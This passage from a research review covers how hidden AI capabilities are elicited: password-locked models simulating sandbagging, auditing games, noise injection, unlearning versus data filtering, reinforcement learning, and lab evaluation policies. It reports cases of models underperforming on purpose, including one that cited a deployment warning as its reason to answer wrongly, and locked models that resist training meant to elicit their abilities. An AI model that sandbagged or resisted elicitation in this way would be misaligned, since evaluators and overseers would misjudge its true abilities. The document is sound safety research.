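Wang and colleagues also traced the cue to the training data. In a late stage of Olmo's pretraining, "Okay" opened 83% of the machine-written examples of step-by-step reasoning. The researchers repeated a shortened version of that stage with "okay" changed to "chicken" throughout. When they started the resulting model's answers with "Chicken", it scored 37.2% on MATH-500, while a model trained on the unedited data scored 2.4% with the same opening.

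## Abilities hidden or removed on purpose

A two-token cue raised Olmo's score from 42% to 78%, but nobody knows whether the model could score even higher. Researchers can't tell how much of an ability an elicitation method has missed unless they know the model's best possible performance. They get around this by hiding an ability themselves, training a model to do badly under ordinary conditions while keeping a way to restore its full performance. They then try to recover that performance by other means.

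These experiments also model the risk of sandbagging, in which a developer hides a dangerous ability from inspectors, or training produces a model that does badly on tests when a high score would lead to restrictions.

### Locking an ability behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced the most common version of this method. They fine-tuned each model on strong answers to prompts that contained a password and on a much weaker model's answers to prompts that didn't. For most tasks, the weaker model was Pythia-1B. The finished model performs well only when the prompt contains the password.

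The researchers locked models with about seven billion parameters on programming, mathematics, critiques of faulty code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. They then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers, without using the password. On tasks with long written answers, one demonstration, repeated many times, was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because a full written answer contains more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise.

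The recovery also spread to problems that weren't in the demonstrations. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics, or one level of difficulty, restored performance on the others. In a model locked on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations from one restored performance on the other. Giving each area its own password didn't prevent this, although it made the locks weaker to begin with. The spread was less even across MMLU subjects, and training on an area outside the lock had little effect. Most likely, the demonstrations taught the models almost nothing about the tasks and mainly stopped them from imitating the weak model.

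When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, a mediocre model, the locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below their true level, however many demonstrations they trained on. This could become a problem if a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people writing the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but it worked well only if the locked model sometimes got an answer right. It did worse on mathematics, where a locked model imitating Pythia-1B rarely solves a problem.

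A lock added by fine-tuning may be only a thin wrapper, like those Jain and colleagues found, and unusually easy to remove. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small networks from scratch to apply chains of simple functions to a few numbers, with the lock in place throughout training. Unlocking them took two to four times as much data as unlocking networks that were locked after training. They still needed little data, but the difference suggests that an ability suppressed since early in training could be harder to recover than most of these experiments imply.

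### Stronger locks

Hofstätter and colleagues strengthened the password lock in *The Elicitation Game* (2025) by adding circuit breaking, which trains a model to change its internal activations as well as its answers when the password is missing. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), prompting and fine-tuning still brought out the hidden ability, but steering the activations did not.

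The 2026 paper disputes the conclusion about steering. Its method pushes a locked model's activations towards those from an honest run. This works as well as fine-tuning on ordinary password locks, but circuit breaking limits what it can undo. For password-locked models, the honest run uses the password, which a real evaluator would not have. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) avoids needing the password by supplying the first words of the model's answer, which partly restores the ability, and using the result as a stand-in for honest behaviour.

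Training does not always bring out a hidden ability. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), locked models resisted reinforcement learning meant to draw out their abilities in biosecurity and AI research, yet kept their performance on unrelated tasks. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a model designed to resist elicitation by training as strongly as possible. The model has a classifier that separates easy problems from hard ones and a password detector.

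Identifying which models are hiding abilities is also hard. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests, and asked a second team to identify those two. The second team classified one of the five models correctly using transcripts, prompts and probes, and two when it could also fine-tune the models. Neither result was better than chance.

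A single demonstration unlocked both underperforming models, but some of the honest ones improved too, including one that gained 10 percentage points on a set of difficult science questions. The size of a gain was also misleading. On a hacking test, one locked model gained about 35 points from one demonstration, although the password restored only 13. Tic-tac-toe was the clearest case of a demonstration teaching something new. Most models scored nearly 100% after seeing one winning game, because their opponent always played the same way and they could copy the moves.

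Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on one task also restored other abilities. Here, it did so for a model that underperformed on many tests, but not for the one that underperformed only on the hacking test. An evaluator who trains a model on the wrong task could therefore miss a single hidden ability.

### Random noise

Random changes to the weights resemble the Hsp90 experiments more closely than demonstrations do, because they don't target a particular ability. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) reasoned that noise should make an honest model worse, but might disrupt whatever makes a sandbagging model underperform before it damages the ability itself.

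They added noise to each model's weights at 100 different strengths, repeated this with five sets of random numbers, and divided the best score by the score without noise. A ratio of 2 means that the best altered copy scored twice as high as the original.

| Model | Cause of underperformance | Test | Ratio when underperforming | Ratio otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | Instruction in the prompt | WMDP (hazardous knowledge) | 1.18 | 1.07 |
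| Mistral-7B | Instruction in the prompt | MMLU | 1.52 | 1.06 |
| Phi-3-medium | Instruction in the prompt | AI2 (school science) | 10.29 | 1.03 |
| Mistral-7B | Password lock | WMDP | 3.12 | 1.01 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Password lock | GSM8K (word problems) | 5.00 | 1.00 |

The largest ratios can exaggerate how much ability the noise recovered. A model that follows an instruction to answer wrongly might get 5% on multiple-choice questions with four options. Noise that made it guess at random would raise its score to 25%, a ratio of 5, without recovering any ability. Guessing can't explain the result for DeepSeek-7B, because GSM8K isn't multiple choice, although that ratio has a wide margin of error.

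The most realistic test involved Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters. Its prompt included an instruction to do its best, but a file it read contained a warning that developers would not deploy a model that did too well at arithmetic. It got 66.6% of 30 GSM8K problems right, and it sometimes cited the warning in its written reasoning as a reason to answer incorrectly. Two copies with added noise got all 30 right and did not mention the warning. If a model had an independent two-in-three chance of solving each problem, it would get a perfect score about once in 190,000 attempts, so picking the best of a few hundred noisy copies doesn't explain the perfect scores.

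Adding noise worked much less well in a later test by Taylor and colleagues, who tried it on the locked models from their auditing game. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models underperformed and 1.038 on tasks where they did not. The difference was statistically significant but too small and inconsistent to identify a locked model. Noise did roughly double the scores of models that had only been told to underperform. One of the locked models underperformed by only 13 percentage points, so it had less to recover than most of the models that Tice and colleagues tested.

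If the comparison with evolution holds, random disturbance should reveal suppressed abilities more often than it completes partial circuits. Noise sometimes reveals suppressed abilities, but does so unreliably when the suppression is trained into the weights. None of these experiments included a partial circuit, so the prediction about partial circuits remains untested. Noise is also a poor way to detect sandbagging, because random changes often improve ordinary models too, as Gan and Isola found.

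### Relearning what was lost

In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured forgetting by comparing how long he took to learn a list with how long he took to relearn it later. Even a list he could no longer recite might leave a trace that made relearning faster. The same measure can reveal differences between neural networks with equal scores.

Hinton and Plaut (1987) analysed an early example in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*. After a network learned one set of associations, learning a second set damaged its performance on the first. Retraining it on some of the original associations also improved its performance on the rest. The retraining data contained nothing about the rest, so the network must still have stored something about them. The spread in password-locked models looks like the same effect.

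Relearning speed can help distinguish a suppressed ability from one the model never learned. The usual way to suppress knowledge after training is unlearning. One popular method, RMU, trains the model to produce meaningless activations when it reads about an unwanted subject, while leaving its activations on other subjects unchanged. The alternative is to filter the subject out of the pretraining data, so the model never learns it.

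Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared unlearning with filtering the training data, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They measured how much medical text a model with 1.8 billion parameters had to be trained on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. A model trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as much text as the unlearned model, and one trained with individual medical words and phrases removed needed 13 times as much as the unlearned model.

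Yet before retraining, the unlearned model was much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered ones. A test at that point would have ranked it as the furthest from medical knowledge, although it was the closest. As with Jain and colleagues' story-writing models, a behavioural test can miss how close a model is to recovering a suppressed ability.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) made a similar comparison with biology, using models of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia.

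| How the researchers removed biology | Retraining steps to catch up | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Removing biology articles before training | 325 | 85 million |
| Also removing medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 350 | 92 million |

The last two rows are relevant to partial circuits. Removing medicine and chemistry from the training data added only 8% to the number of steps needed to relearn biology. If training on those subjects gives a network many of the parts it needs for biology, as one might expect, removing them should have slowed relearning considerably. However, half of the retraining data came from subjects other than biology, which may have made up for some of the missing background.

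### Ten thousand steps

In the largest of these experiments, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The removed documents made up between 5% and 9% of the total, depending on the filter and the stage of training. On unrelated subjects, the models did about as well as one trained on unfiltered data.

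The researchers then retrained the models on text about the missing subject. The filtered models remained resistant to learning it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. Earlier studies had typically undone such safeguards within a few hundred steps.

Fine-tuning on unrelated text soon undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores on the removed subject unchanged. Unrelated text contains none of the missing knowledge, so fine-tuning on it can restore that knowledge only if the model still has it. This makes such fine-tuning a better test for suppression than relearning speed alone.

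The filtered models also answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Evidently they could read and use technical biology but lacked the facts. In that sense they had part of what the task required, but unlike with a partial circuit, a prompt alone could supply the rest.

### Is relearning speed a reliable measure?

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) rewrote the weights of O'Brien's filtered and unfiltered models without changing their behaviour. The filtered model's advantage could then disappear or even reverse, which makes it less clear how much of the filtered models' resistance came from missing knowledge.

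This is possible because different weights can produce the same output but respond differently to training. For example, 3 × 4 and 6 × 2 both equal 12, but adding 0.1 to the second number raises the first product by 0.3 and the second by 0.6. A network contains many such products, and the sizes of the weights in each one affect how quickly the network learns.

Rosati and colleagues trained the models for only a few hundred steps, and even after the rewriting, the filtered model did somewhat worse than the original unfiltered one on questions outside its training data. Their result therefore leaves open whether filtered models would have caught up in O'Brien's longer runs, but it does show that relearning speed depends on more than the information already in a network. They also constructed a simple mathematical example in which the model's internal representation contains no information about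 the right answer, yet the model learns the answer in one training step.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found a case where adding suppression to filtering made relearning slower than filtering alone did. They filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data and, in one version, also trained the model throughout pretraining to get worse at predicting some of the removed text. The table shows how much medical text their models with about one billion parameters needed to match an unfiltered model's predictions.

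| Treatment | Medical tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual words and phrases | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

Neither the first model nor the last had learned from the removed documents in the ordinary way, yet one needed about 20 times as much text as the other. Slow relearning can therefore occur because earlier training worked against an ability, as well as because the model has few of the parts.

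The first figure is also very low. After training on about 20 billion tokens of other text, the model caught up with only 100,000 tokens of medical text. Predicting medical text is easier than answering questions about it, and some of the gain may have come from learning the style and vocabulary of research papers. EDL estimates how much a model learned from a text, which the amount of text doesn't measure. But the result shows that a model can lack a whole subject and still need very little training to match an ordinary model on at least one measure of it.

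### Complete circuits behind a lock

Researchers can confirm that a password-locked model has its hidden ability by entering the password, which lets them score other methods of eliciting it. This reliance on a password is also the main limit of the evidence, because no prompt would make a partial circuit work. Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having a capability only if some reasonable prompt would bring it out, and they designed locked models to test for capabilities of that kind.

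A single demonstration can unlock a hidden ability because the model needs to learn only which of two existing behaviours to produce. But completing a partial circuit can take a long search even when little information is missing, as in the parity task. An evaluator could therefore recover every ability that colleagues had hidden behind passwords and still not know whether the same amount of fine-tuning would complete a partial circuit.

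## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or surfaces them

Unlike a password-locked model, an ordinary base model has no password that researchers can use to check whether it already had an ability before training improved its performance. This question has been most disputed for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which developers use to improve models at mathematics and programming.

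### How the training works

For each problem, the model writes a group of solutions. A program checks each final answer, or runs the code on a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the successful solutions more likely and the failures less likely. In GRPO, the method most of these studies use, the strength of the push on each solution is

(its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

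If 4 of 16 solutions are right, each right one gets a push of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and every push is zero. The model therefore learns nothing from a problem it never solves, and very little from one it solves once in 10,000 attempts, because only about one group of 16 in every 625 would contain a success.

This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly surfaces abilities. Researchers can check this with pass@k, which measures how often a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. If a trained model reliably solves a problem that the base model also solves within 50 attempts, training made an existing ability more reliable. If the base model fails in all of 1,000 attempts, training may have added something.

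### The case for surfacing

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and to Llama-3.1-8B, on six sets of mathematics problems. The trained models did better on a single attempt. But as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every set. On the Minerva set, the 32-billion-parameter base model's solve rate was about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version's when each had 128 attempts.

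A model can improve on average and still solve fewer problems when given many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, so with 128 attempts it almost certainly solves both. Training raises its success rate to 90% on one problem and cuts it to 0.1% on the other. Its average single-attempt score rises from 5% to 45%, but its pass@128, the expected share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts, falls from nearly 100% to about 56%.

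Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning, when it always chose its most likely next token, and right afterwards. When they sampled 64 answers to each problem from the model before reinforcement learning, at least one answer was correct for every problem. But these problems were not hard for the model, since a single random attempt succeeded 23.5% of the time on average and four attempts were enough for 60% of them. The result shows how training affected problems the model could already solve fairly easily, but it provides little evidence about harder ones.

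Reinforcement learning may surface abilities in ways other than making a model's most likely answers more frequent. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3-4B-Base, whose single-attempt score on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 10.0% to 19.3% with reinforcement learning. A sampling method that favours text to which the base model already assigns high probability gave no consistent gain on AIME. The researchers then generated solutions with the base model, substituting the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain.

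An opening cue accounted for part of this, as in the earlier experiments with "Okay" and "Alright". But later substitutions contributed more, and using the base model's first choices where the two models disagreed recovered much less. Training had therefore changed a few decisions, and the base model could carry out nearly everything that followed from them.

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and programming. In *NeuReasoner*, Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues (2026) tried to match the "thinking mode" that Qwen3 models acquire after pretraining by using elaborate prompts. They succeeded on arithmetic and code but not on tasks involving risk and decisions under uncertainty. The failure of one prompting method is only weak evidence that training added the abilities these tasks require.

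### The case for adding

One reply is that most studies stop training too early. When Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for another 2,000 steps after its progress seemed to have stopped, its accuracy, ignoring formatting errors, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. They call this a modest gain in reasoning. But a higher success rate does not show that the earlier model could never have found those answers.

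In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) cite ProRL, a 2025 project, as evidence that prolonged training can make previously inaccessible problems solvable. They tested this in a setting where every step is visible, training a small network to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". The network had to reduce a long string to one letter within 256 tokens. On harder problems, applying one rule at a time takes too many tokens, so the network needed shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a".

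Before reinforcement learning, the network solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards, it solved some of them within 16 attempts. Shortcuts began to spread only after about 5,000 rounds of training, so a shorter run would not have shown them.

The researchers also varied what the network had learned beforehand. Networks that had rarely seen several shortening steps in a row never reliably developed shortcuts. Showing them more shortening steps, mostly in isolation, did not help. This is close to the experiment missing from the backtracking study, because it changes what a network has learned before further training and measures what that training can then build.

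They found a similar result in Qwen3-4B, which they first taught to simplify logic circuits one gate at a time. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted the length limit but rarely solved longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, on four groups of 40 circuits in order of increasing difficulty, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 with 16 attempts each. On 7 of 9 circuits, it also correctly used a shortcut that training had never demonstrated or required.

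Training demonstrably added a set of shorter procedures. Without the length limit, however, the earlier model might have solved many of the same circuits the slow way, and the test might have shown a much smaller change.

A curriculum can also help reinforcement learning past the point where every attempt fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, repeated three steps three times with each of five models of seven or eight billion parameters:

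1. They sampled up to 256 answers per training problem to find the limit of what the model could solve.
2. They fine-tuned it on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near that limit, half of them just beyond it.
3. They ran reinforcement learning on a range of problems chosen to include both hard ones and ones the model could sometimes solve.

Curriculum training raised pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, by 9.8 percentage points on average across two years of AIME and MATH-500. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The five starting models had left 538 problems unsolved between them. The curriculum-trained versions solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that the starting models had solved.

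The teacher's solutions could have supplied the missing knowledge, so the gain doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do alone. Yue and colleagues found that imitating a stronger model can extend what a base model can solve. Cai and colleagues' starting scores are also suspiciously low. Their Qwen3-8B solved 12.2% of the 2025 AIME problems in 256 attempts, whereas Zhang and colleagues report 20.8% for the model's base version on a single attempt. Prompts or length limits may explain the difference. If so, the model could already have solved some of the 226 problems before training.

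### Learning to connect two functions

In the experiment closest to completing a partial circuit, researchers first taught a model the parts and then trained only the connection. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 25 functions that alter strings of text. One, for example, removes repeated letters, and another puts marks around each character.

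In the first stage, the model learned each function separately, until it could apply the function given only its name. In the second, it practised applying two functions in a row and received a reward if the final string was right. The researchers then tested it on functions that had not appeared in the second stage.

| Second stage of training | Accuracy with two functions | Accuracy with three functions |
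|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Imitating its own correct two-function solutions | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two functions | 64% | 27–30% |

The model trained on chains of two functions also reached 15% accuracy on chains of four, up from about 1%. More practice on single functions raised accuracy on those to about 90% but barely improved accuracy on longer chains.

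Several controls make memorisation an unlikely explanation. The functions had meaningless names, such as "func_16", and their definitions never appeared in the second stage. The test used new combinations, many of them longer than any in training. The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown, but had practised combining only string functions, improved from 17% to 35% accuracy on three-number puzzles, while a model without those basics failed completely.

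The kinds of mistake changed too. On three-function problems, the earlier model ignored the combination altogether in more than half of its failures. After training, this never happened, and most remaining errors were in applying a single function.

Yuan and colleagues compared pass@k to test whether training had only reweighted existing solutions. On one- and two-function problems, the first-stage model caught up as attempts increased, as Yue and colleagues would predict. On harder problems, the gap widened. With five functions, it grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024.

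This rules out the idea that the earlier model could solve these problems about as well if given 1,024 attempts, but training may still have made rare correct solutions more common. If training raised a success rate from 0.01% to 4%, the gap would be 4 points on one attempt and about 90 points with 1,024, even though the earlier model could already produce correct solutions. The comparison with imitation doesn't settle the question either. Abdulsalam and colleagues found that imitation copies the useless steps in a successful solution along with the useful ones, while GRPO also discourages steps that are common in failures, so GRPO may simply be better at selecting useful steps.

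Another possible explanation is that the second stage restored a suppressed ability. Llama's pretraining data surely included nested functions, but the first stage trained it only on single functions. It may have learned to treat every problem as a single function, a habit the second stage then removed. The failure of imitation on two-function problems is some evidence against this, since a few demonstrations were enough to unlock many password-locked models.

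The analogy with circuits is also incomplete, because Yuan and colleagues verified the separate skills by testing the model's answers and did not identify the components that apply each function or the ones that connect them. The experiment does show that a model can have all the separate skills, score near zero on combining them, and then gain that ability through training on a simpler case.

### When combining skills fails

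Other studies also find that training on separate skills rarely teaches a model to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that after reinforcement learning, models often scored above 69% on each of two mathematical skills but mostly failed problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks improves the individual skills, but training on individual skills does not improve performance on combined tasks. *Composition-RL* (2026) has the best evidence from ordinary mathematics. Compared with reinforcement learning on single problems, training on pairs of linked problems raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% in a four-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% in a 30-billion-parameter one.

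Some combinations are harder to learn than others. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models learned Countdown solutions that split the work evenly before they learned long, lopsided ones. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models learning to program simulations of bouncing objects went from near zero to 60–70% on unseen combinations of features, but stayed near zero on new kinds of motion.

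Two studies contradict Yuan and colleagues more directly. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of three to five calculations worked well if the model had first seen worked examples of two-calculation chains. Without those examples, the training produced no improvement, although the model had all the individual skills. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) conclude from program-writing experiments that reinforcement learning preserves the ability to combine skills but doesn't extend it to greater depth.

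The first contradiction may be explained by whether the model ever succeeded by chance. Yuan and colleagues began with problems that combined two functions, which their model could sometimes solve. *Select and Improve* began with problems of at least three steps. A model with no practice at combining skills might fail all of these and get no training signal. If so, reinforcement learning cannot complete a partial circuit that never produces a right answer, unless easier problems or demonstrations first provide some successes. This explanation would not account for Ma and Anand's result, because their models could already combine skills.

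### What pass@k can get wrong

With enough attempts, a model can get the right answer without having the ability. The parity network that has learned nothing is right half the time, so it has a 99.9% chance of at least one correct answer in ten attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Real models gain less from guessing because they repeat the same wrong answers, but a pass@256 score on AIME still needs checking for lucky guesses.

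Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. The base model had solved 25 of these, 24 of them with valid reasoning in at least one solution. On AIME, the figure was five out of six, excluding one unclear case. Lucky guesses are less of a concern in programming, since code is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

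Too few attempts cause the opposite error, and even a model that fails 1,024 times in a row could have a success rate of 0.29%. Yue and colleagues included no worked examples in the base models' prompts, so their results may understate what those models could do. This strengthens their conclusion but weakens any claim that a base model couldn't solve a problem.

### Four regimes

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose replacing the question of which training method creates abilities with the question of what a model can practically produce on a limited budget. They call this its accessible support. Many forms of reinforcement learning penalise the model for moving away from the base model. In the ideal case, the new probability of a response is proportional to

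(its old probability) × e^(reward ÷ β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose correct responses have a total probability of 1 in 10,000 and a reward of 1, and all others have a reward of 0. With β at 0.2, training raises the chance of a correct response to only 1.5%. With β at 0.1, it rises to 69%. A large and sudden gain can therefore come from reweighting alone. But if the old probability is zero, the new one is zero too.

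Li and Liu sort outcomes into four regimes.

| Regime | What the base model can do | What improvement requires |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Produces the behaviour under ordinary sampling | Examples or rewards that make it more consistent |
| Tail reweighting | Produces it rarely, but within a larger number of attempts | A way to select the rare successes |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Cannot reliably get through a series of unlikely intermediate steps | Search, rewards for partial progress, or tools |
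| Unsupported | Does not produce it at all | New information or a different learning process |

The 29 problems in Du and colleagues' study are examples of tail reweighting. Long chains of functions look more like barrier crossing, with the two-function problems as partial progress. In the curriculum study, the teacher's solutions may have brought some unsupported problems within reach.

A partial circuit usually belongs in one of the last two regimes. Completing it is barrier crossing if its parts produce useful intermediate results that training can reward. Otherwise the ability is unsupported, however many parts are present. Li and Liu's scheme, like the earlier division into latent and absent capabilities, does not distinguish circuits by how nearly complete they are. It can help predict which kind of training will work, but not how long that training will take.

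### Facts and the word "new"

Part of the dispute is over what counts as a new skill. Yuan and colleagues count a systematic combination of existing skills as new if it lets a model solve problems it previously could not. Nobody in the dispute argues that reinforcement learning taught their model the functions being combined. Yuan and colleagues also agree with Yue and colleagues that, on problems a model can already solve, reinforcement learning mostly reweights its answers. Inspecting the model's internals has not settled the matter, since the 13 features that rose during training could be new components or more selective versions of old ones.

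Some of the disagreements are also about facts. Yue and colleagues found that base models consistently overtook their trained versions when both had many attempts. But in Cai and colleagues' comparison, ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12% to 37% and lowered Llama's on MATH-500 from 74% to 55%. Researchers also disagree about whether a model can learn to combine skills from rewards alone. To help settle this, they could take the original Llama, before any training on single functions, give it the definitions of Yuan's functions in the prompt, and ask it to combine them. If it did well, the later training mostly restored an ability it already had.

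## What capability evaluations can miss

An important question in deciding whether to release a model is whether anyone could get a dangerous ability out of it before the next round of tests, and how much training that would take. This matters more to the decision than whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or surfaces existing ones, which can be left open. Developers, regulators and evaluation groups have written rules about how hard evaluators should try to draw out abilities, but these rules cover suppressed abilities much more fully than partial circuits.

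### What the rules require

Evaluators often start with a helpful-only model, a version that follows instructions and has not been trained to refuse harmful ones. They write prompts for it and give it tools such as a web browser, usually inside a scaffold, a program that lets the model work through a task in many steps. Some also fine-tune it on the dangerous task or similar ones.

Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in late 2024, required evaluators to use models with at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and refusing less, and to consider what realistic attackers could achieve with their own fine-tuning. Anthropic committed to repeating the full assessment once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation methods had accumulated, or sooner if training had scaled up enough. It also committed to making informal forecasts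 of how much the results might rise with further training in the meantime. Version 3 replaced this policy in 2026 and relies more on regular risk reports. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports one critic's objection that Version 3 abandons commitments to slow down or stop when Anthropic cannot show that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the changes as necessary for flexibility.

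The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for testing with the model's strongest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses. It gives fine-tuning as an example of what to add if OpenAI plans to release the weights. It also treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set alert thresholds meant to be reached before a model becomes dangerous. They ask for suitable scaffolding and other enhancements but don't specifically require fine-tuning.

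The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, goes further. Developers who sign it agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation techniques, including fine-tuning, and to at least match the elicitation that relevant misusers could manage. They also agree to leave a safety margin for tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability and for improvements after the assessment. The code does not set the size of this margin, and none of these documents specifies a number of fine-tuning examples or training steps.

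*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published policies of 12 developers against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score on risk analysis and evaluation was 17%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would get only 39%. Every developer scored below 25% on stating how much risk it will accept. Without that figure, nobody can work out how large a safety margin should be. The scores cover only written commitments, and a developer may test more thoroughly than its policy requires.

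In its 2024 elicitation guidelines, METR advises evaluators to read failed attempts and separate spurious failures, such as a refusal or a badly formatted command, from real ones. A model with a partial circuit would fail in a way that looks real, because changing its prompts or tools would not fix the problem. According to *Frontier Lag*, the UK AI Security Institute treats a benchmark result as a snapshot and puts more weight on the trend across models and elicitation methods.

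### How large the gap is

In an early, broad survey, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated how much extra computing power for training would match the gains from techniques such as better prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning data. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Each figure applies to a particular benchmark, usually one that suited the technique, so a typical gain on a dangerous task could be smaller.

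METR's measurements from 2024 suggest training matters more than prompting. OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 after its first release raised the model's score on METR's agent tasks by about 26 percentage points. METR's improvements to prompts, tools and scaffolding added about 8 points, a gain that was not statistically significant.

*Frontier Lag* gives more recent figures, based on public scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software fixes. In its illustration, a weaker scaffold retains about 53% of performance and weaker tools about 69%. Both comparisons also switch to an older model, so they overstate the effect of the scaffold and tools. But small shortfalls can compound. If nine independent aspects of a test each retain 95% of performance, together they retain only 63%.

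OpenAI ran the most relevant experiment in 2025, before releasing the weights of its model gpt-oss. Eric Wallace and colleagues describe it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They used reinforcement learning to make the model as capable as they could at hacking challenges and, with web browsing, at tasks related to biological threats. The resulting models still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" danger level in both areas. This helped persuade OpenAI to release the weights. METR published a summary of its review of the methodology in October 2025.

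The training in this experiment could have completed some partial circuits. But reinforcement learning might not complete a circuit that never produces a correct answer, even if good demonstrations or a curriculum could.

### A safety argument that depends on limited capabilities

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The report's first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Its stated limitations include the possibility that relevant capabilities change suddenly with scale.

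In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to its training against harmful behaviour, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was relatively lightweight, and its only source was Anthropic's internal version of the report.

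An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited can fail when the model gains a new ability, whereas safeguards might still work. The argument therefore depends on how well evaluators know those limits and how long the limits will last.

In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, one of the main models in the report, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, and METR could not establish an upper bound on its capabilities. METR still thought that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR had seen the model misread nuanced instructions and, on an open-ended research task, focus on the wrong measures of success. The tests did not measure how much training would correct these weaknesses.

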